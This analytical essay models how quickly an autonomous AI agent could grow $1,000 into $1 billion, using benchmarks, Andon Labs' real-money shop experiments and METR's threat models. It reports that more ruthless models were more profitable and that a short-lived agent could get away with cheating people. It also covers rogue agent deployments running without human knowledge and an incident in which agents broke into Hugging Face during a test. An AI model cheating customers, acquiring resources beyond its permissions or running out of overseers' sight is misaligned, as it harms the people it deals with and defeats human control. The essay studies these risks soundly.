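Models improve so fast that a result from spring may be out of date by autumn. Grok's best score on Vending-Bench 2 rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7. The top score on the test roughly doubled between early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led, and November, when Gemini 4 Carbon did.

Doubling the score cut the implied doubling time only from 91 days to 72, because ending the year with twice as much money takes just one more doubling. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the best scores, which rise by $822 a month. On that trend, it would take nearly five years to get from Astra's score to the estimated $63,000 for a strong human strategy. Even $63,000 implies a doubling time of 52 days, at which money would grow a million-fold in just under three years.

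The gains are also uneven. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5. Fable 5.2 made nearly twice Fable 5.1's $5,422 but still less than Opus 5. A forecast based on the maker's general progress would have been wrong about both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

In tests with real money, AI agents have so far gone from no customers to a few. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had no outside revenue, and Claude Fable 5.2 later made eleven sales in about the same time. Losses were similar, with the seven agents losing 17% of their cash before inference costs and Andon Labs' fifteen businesses losing 18%. The two tests gave agents different amounts of money and different tools, and the comparison covers only a few dozen decisions about what to sell.

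Past losses are weaker evidence against future growth than they seem, because an agent's prospects change abruptly at break-even. An agent that keeps reinvesting will lose everything if it gets back 95 cents on the dollar, but can compound its money if it gets back $1.05. Fable 5.2 would have needed 2.45 times its sales on the same spending to break even, and 3.7 times to earn a 50% return. If its revenue per dollar spent doubled every six months, as assumed for returns in an earlier example, it would break even in about eight months and earn a 50% return in just over eleven.

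Nobody has measured such a trend in real sales. A dozen sales across fifteen businesses are too few to show one, and rivals using the same models would compete for the same customers. A longer trial would help more than another ranking of models. It would need to give one agent $1,000 and another $10,000, charge both for inference and run for several months.

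## Paths that take weeks, months and years

No test has yet shown an agent compounding money it earned from outside customers, so any path from $1,000 to $1 billion rests on assumptions. The three paths below all assume that the agent starts with $1,000, spends its whole stake on compute each cycle, has no fixed costs, never loses money in a cycle and earns the same percentage return at every stake size. The paths differ in return, cycle length and reinvestment rate.

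| | Fast path | Middle path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return per cycle | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Cycle length | 2 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| Reinvestment rate | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Growth per cycle | 100% | 45% | 20% |
| Cycles for a million-fold | 19.9 | 37.2 | 75.8 |
| Time | 40 days | 8.6 months | 6.2 years |

The slow path takes 57 times as long as the fast one because it needs 3.8 times as many cycles and each cycle lasts 15 times as long.

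### What each path requires

An agent that spends its whole stake each cycle and reaches $1 billion at a constant return has to sell at least $1 billion of work in its last cycle, because its closing stake comes out of that cycle's sales. Last-cycle sales are between $1 billion and $1.04 billion on all three paths, but the time the agent has to find the customers differs.

| In the last cycle | Fast path | Middle path | Slow path |
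|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Time in which to sell about $1 billion | 2 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| The same sales as a yearly rate | $183 billion | $54 billion | $13 billion |
| H100 chips rented | 2.7 million | 1.0 million | 295,000 |

The chip counts use Sarı's on-demand price of $3.92 an hour. For comparison, Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion in May 2026, and the whole xAI data centre it agreed to rent holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

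The **forty-day path** depends on getting customers' money back almost at once. Next-day card settlement takes 1.4 days on average, which leaves about 14 hours of each cycle for buying compute, finding customers and doing the work. Stripe's instant payouts are quicker, but the business would reach their daily limit around day 13. A new seller's usual seven-day wait for the first payout would alone lengthen the path by almost a fifth.

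The agent also needs 200 customers for $10 jobs in its first two days and 100 million in its last two. In Bottleneck Labs' three-day test, seven agents sent 2,797 emails and bought 76 ad impressions without gaining any users. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* ran for 77 hours, in which an agent on the fast path would have tripled its money, but all fifteen businesses lost money.

Losses matter less on the fast path because so little time passes. If there is a 1% chance each week that a provider closes the one account everything runs through, the agent has a 94% chance of completing the fast path, 69% for the middle path and 4% for the slow path.

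**The path of eight and a half months** assumes a seven-day cycle and a 90% reinvestment rate. The cycle is realistic for an agent that takes card payments in the United States. The money arrives after three days on average, leaving four to find customers and do the work. Dollar bank transfers would take the whole week to arrive, and payment for hourly work on a freelance platform would take nearly two weeks. The reinvestment rate is also generous. With a 25% tax on profits and nothing paid to an owner, the path takes ten months.

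The assumed 50% return is more plausible for a single purchase than for a business. Claude Opus 5.5 probably earned more than that on its soda in the simulated vending machine. But to stay on the middle path, an agent has to repeat that return 37 times while its weekly spending rises from $1,000 to nearly $700 million.

Newer models could bring agents closer to such returns without any change in prices. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research assignments without human help in October 2026, compared with 23% in March. If a similar doubling happened in paid work, an agent that gets back 75 cents for each dollar it spends would get back $1.50, the middle path's return. Such a doubling is far from certain, because OpenAI's assignments come from its own researchers, who aren't choosing among competing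 suppliers. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that people have to correct, and a customer who found them would want a refund.

The slow path takes about six years and requires much less of each cycle. A 30-day cycle is long enough to get paid for hourly freelance work, with more than two weeks to spare, but too short for monthly invoices with 30 days to pay. A 20% gross margin is ordinary. Even so, the stake grows 9.2-fold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's revenue run rate grew in 2025 with billions of dollars of outside money. At ninefold a year, million-fold growth takes 6.3 years.

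The AI agent Luna runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco. After about five months, the shop had a little over $60,000 left of its $100,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). It had taken in about $20,000, and its AI had cost about the same. On the slow path, $100,000 would have grown to about $250,000 in that time.

The experiment may have lost more than the shop's balance shows. The shop spent a little under $60,000 from its budget and sales. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month would account for $37,500, leaving about $22,000 for stock and two employees' wages. That could hardly also cover the $20,000 AI bill Andon Labs owes Anthropic. If Andon Labs pays the bill separately, the experiment has lost closer to $60,000 than $40,000.

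A shop with a lease is expensive to start, and a cheaper business, a vending machine, has done better. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that by late 2025 the best models were running Andon Labs' vending machine in Anthropic's offices at a profit, after earlier models had given goods away. This is evidence that models can earn a positive return from real customers, but not that they can compound it, since the profit came from a single machine.

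An agent on a six-year path also has to keep its suppliers, customers and accounts for six years. According to etailment, Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that more ruthless models had been more profitable in the company's tests. An agent that planned to finish in 40 days might get away with such behaviour. Over six years, the people it had cheated would have time to complain to its payment company.

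### Which assumption matters most

The middle path is good for testing the inputs because none of them is extreme. The table changes one input at a time, and its last column gives the value of that input at which the path would take twice as long, about 17 months.

| Input | Change | New time | Value that doubles the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale exponent | from 1 to 0.8 | 3.8 years | 0.91 |
| Chance that a cycle loses all the money at work | from 0 to 10% | 2.1 years | about 6% |
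| Cycle length | from 7 to 14 days | 17 months | 14 days |
| Return per cycle | from 50% to 25% | 16 months | 23% |
| Reinvestment rate | from 90% to 45% | 16 months | 41% |
| Starting stake | from $1,000 to $10,000 | 7.1 months | a tenth of a cent |
| Fixed costs | from 0 to $100 a week | 8.7 months | just under $450 a week |

The scale exponent has the largest effect on the time by a wide margin. Lowering it from 1 to only 0.91 doubles the time. The continuous formula gives 3.8 years, while calculating each weekly cycle separately gives 3.3 years, still more than four times the original time.

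The row for losing cycles is for an agent that knows the odds and stakes the Kelly share, which is 68% of its money when the chance of loss is 10%. With a 5% chance of losing the whole stake each week, an agent that kept staking all its money would have about a one in seven chance of finishing the path, while one that staked the Kelly share would typically finish in 15 months.

Halving the return slows growth as much as halving the reinvestment rate, because the growth rate is the product of the two. Doubling the return to 100% would shorten the path to five months, but the reinvestment rate can only rise from 90% to 100%, which would save 22 days.

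The starting stake and fixed costs have the least effect on how long growth takes, unless fixed costs are high enough to prevent it. Starting with ten times more money saves 43 days. Fixed costs of $100 a week add less than five days, and $250 a week adds 15. At $450 a week, they take everything the agent would otherwise keep, so it never grows. A forecaster should therefore check at the start whether fixed costs prevent growth, and can mostly ignore them after that.

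On the slow path, an agent with $1,000 keeps $200 of profit every 30 days, so a bill of $100 a week would ruin it. An agent that started with $10,000 could pay that bill and still reach $1 billion in about 5.3 years. Losing cycles also do more damage when returns are lower. A 5% chance of losing a cycle's spending lengthens the fast path from 40 days to 56 and the slow path from 6.2 years to nearly 18, even if the agent spends the best possible share of its money each cycle.

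Small errors in several inputs can cause a longer delay together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the middle path's return is really 40%, its reinvestment rate 80%, its cycle ten days and its scale exponent 0.95. Made one at a time, these changes add 54, 27, 112 and 115 days, which would bring the total to 568 days. Made together, they bring it to 717 days, almost two years, even though each of the original figures would have looked reasonable on its own.

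### A path with three different limits

A real agent's limits would change as it grew. The path below splits the million-fold growth into three phases of 100-fold each, and a different limit sets the pace in each phase. Every phase starts with a 50% return and a 90% reinvestment rate, as on the middle path. These figures and all the other terms are assumptions.

| Phase | What sets the pace | Assumed terms | Time |
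|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $100,000 | Fixed costs | 7-day cycles, $400 a week in fixed costs | 128 days |
| $100,000 to $10 million | Payment delays | 45-day cycles, because larger customers pay on monthly invoices | 18 months |
| $10 million to $1 billion | Customers | 45-day cycles, scale exponent of 0.5 | 6.0 years |

The whole path takes 7.8 years, and the last phase takes three quarters of it.

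In its first week the agent makes $450 of profit and pays $400 of it in bills, so it needs six weeks to double its first $1,000. Without fixed costs, it would need less than two. After that the bills quickly stop mattering. From $100,000 on, the same $400 a week would add only about a week to the remaining time, so the table leaves it out.

The second phase has the same return and number of cycles as the first would have had without bills. It takes more than four times as long as the first because each cycle lasts 45 days. An agent that persuaded its larger customers to pay within a week would save 15 months. Nearly every other improvement available at this size would save less time. Doubling the return to 100%, for example, would save about eight months.

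In the third phase the agent has more money than it can use well. Its growth rate at $1 billion is a tenth of what it was at $10 million. Faster payment would help much less here, because it would mostly add to the unused cash. The agent needs new kinds of work, and each would probably have to start with the slower growth of a business new to its market.

Most of the uncertainty is also in this phase. The whole path would take 3.4 years if returns held constant after $10 million, 4.4 years at an exponent of 0.8, and about 30 years if profit stopped rising altogether. The first two phases are the same in all these cases. An observer who saw the agent turn $1,000 into $100,000 in 128 days and extended the trend would expect $1 billion after 13 months.

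The long last phase gives people more time to notice such an agent. The agent passes $1 million after about 13 months and then spends 6.7 years above that, with large customers, large invoices and a growing cash balance.

### How to judge someone else's claim

Most claims about how fast an agent could get rich leave out at least one input. Asking five questions reveals most of these omissions.

1. Is the figure a stake or revenue? Luna's shop took in $20,000 while its stake fell by almost $40,000. A claim about revenue needs a margin before anyone can turn it into growth, and a claim about a valuation needs more than that.

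2. Is it a level or a rate? "Earns $10,000 a month" is a level and has no doubling time. "Returns 50%" is not yet a rate either, since it could mean 50% a week or 50% a year. A rate also has to describe the agent's own money. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October, TechRadar reports. That is very fast growth, but in what the agents cost, and no agent grew richer by it.

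3. Is it the best run or the typical one? If a thousand people each try an agent and one of them posts the result, the result says little about the other 999. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the typical business, with as many doing better as worse, lost $134, and the two that made the most sales, four each, lost $177 and $134. Averages over repeated runs are much safer. Andon Labs gives a range of plus or minus $2,094 around Claude Opus 5's average balance on the simulated vending machine, which looks wide but changes the doubling time only from 77 days to 87.

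4. Who paid for the inference? Bottleneck Labs' seven agents spent almost eight times as much on inference as on everything else, so leaving it out hides most of the loss. A developer with free credits, or a company testing its own model, can report a profit that a self-funding agent would never see.

5. Does the return have to hold as the stake grows? Dividing $1 billion by the length of the last cycle gives the sales per day that the claim requires at the end. If no market for that work is anywhere near so large, the constant return has to fail at some point, and the forecast should explain where.

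Answering these questions can also strengthen a claim. If someone answers all five with measured figures, others can check the forecast. If the answers are also favourable, a short doubling time is worth taking seriously, even when the final date looks absurd.

### METR's hundreds of millions

METR's 2024 threat model estimated that rogue agents that took over 5% of one existing kind of fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR uses this often-repeated figure to support its argument that a shortage of money need not stop such agents from spreading. The figure is not a forecast of how quickly they would become rich, though people sometimes read it as one.

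The estimate gives revenue before costs for agents that already hold 5% of a market, with no starting sum or date for reaching that share. It isn't based on an actual run, so the question of whether the run was typical doesn't apply. A market share limits income, and growth beyond that limit requires taking a larger share or entering another market.

Even if the figure means $300 million a year, it gives little information about timing. The table shows when an agent on each of the three paths would reach that revenue, and how long it would take to collect $1 billion if its revenue then stayed at that level.

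| | Reaches $300 million a year | Holds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast path | after 19 days | after 6.7 years |
| Middle path | after 5 months | after 11.5 years |
| Slow path | after 4.5 years | after 25 years |

All three agents are consistent with METR's estimate. The fast agent reaches its ceiling almost immediately but still needs years to collect $1 billion, because its profit has stopped compounding. If the whole $300 million a year were profit, it would take a little over three years.

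Since then, METR has published mostly on what agents can do and whether people could keep control of them. In late 2025 it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and judged that over the next six months, agents on the existing trend were unlikely to be able to "acquire, maintain and defend the resources" they would need to run independently. Its main reason was that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. For example, agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR added that a sudden break in the trend could overturn this judgement, and the six months have now passed.

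METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A rogue deployment inside an AI company might run on hardware that the company already pays for. It would then not need to earn money, so doubling times would not limit it.

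That possibility became less abstract in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), given to a subcommittee in September on METR's behalf, discusses the incident and ways to anticipate others like it.

The latest of these publications, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research. Its full title adds that these are becoming harder to measure. Better abilities would probably raise an agent's return per cycle, but they would do less to shorten the time customers take to pay. A forecaster using METR's results would still have to find out how many customers there are.
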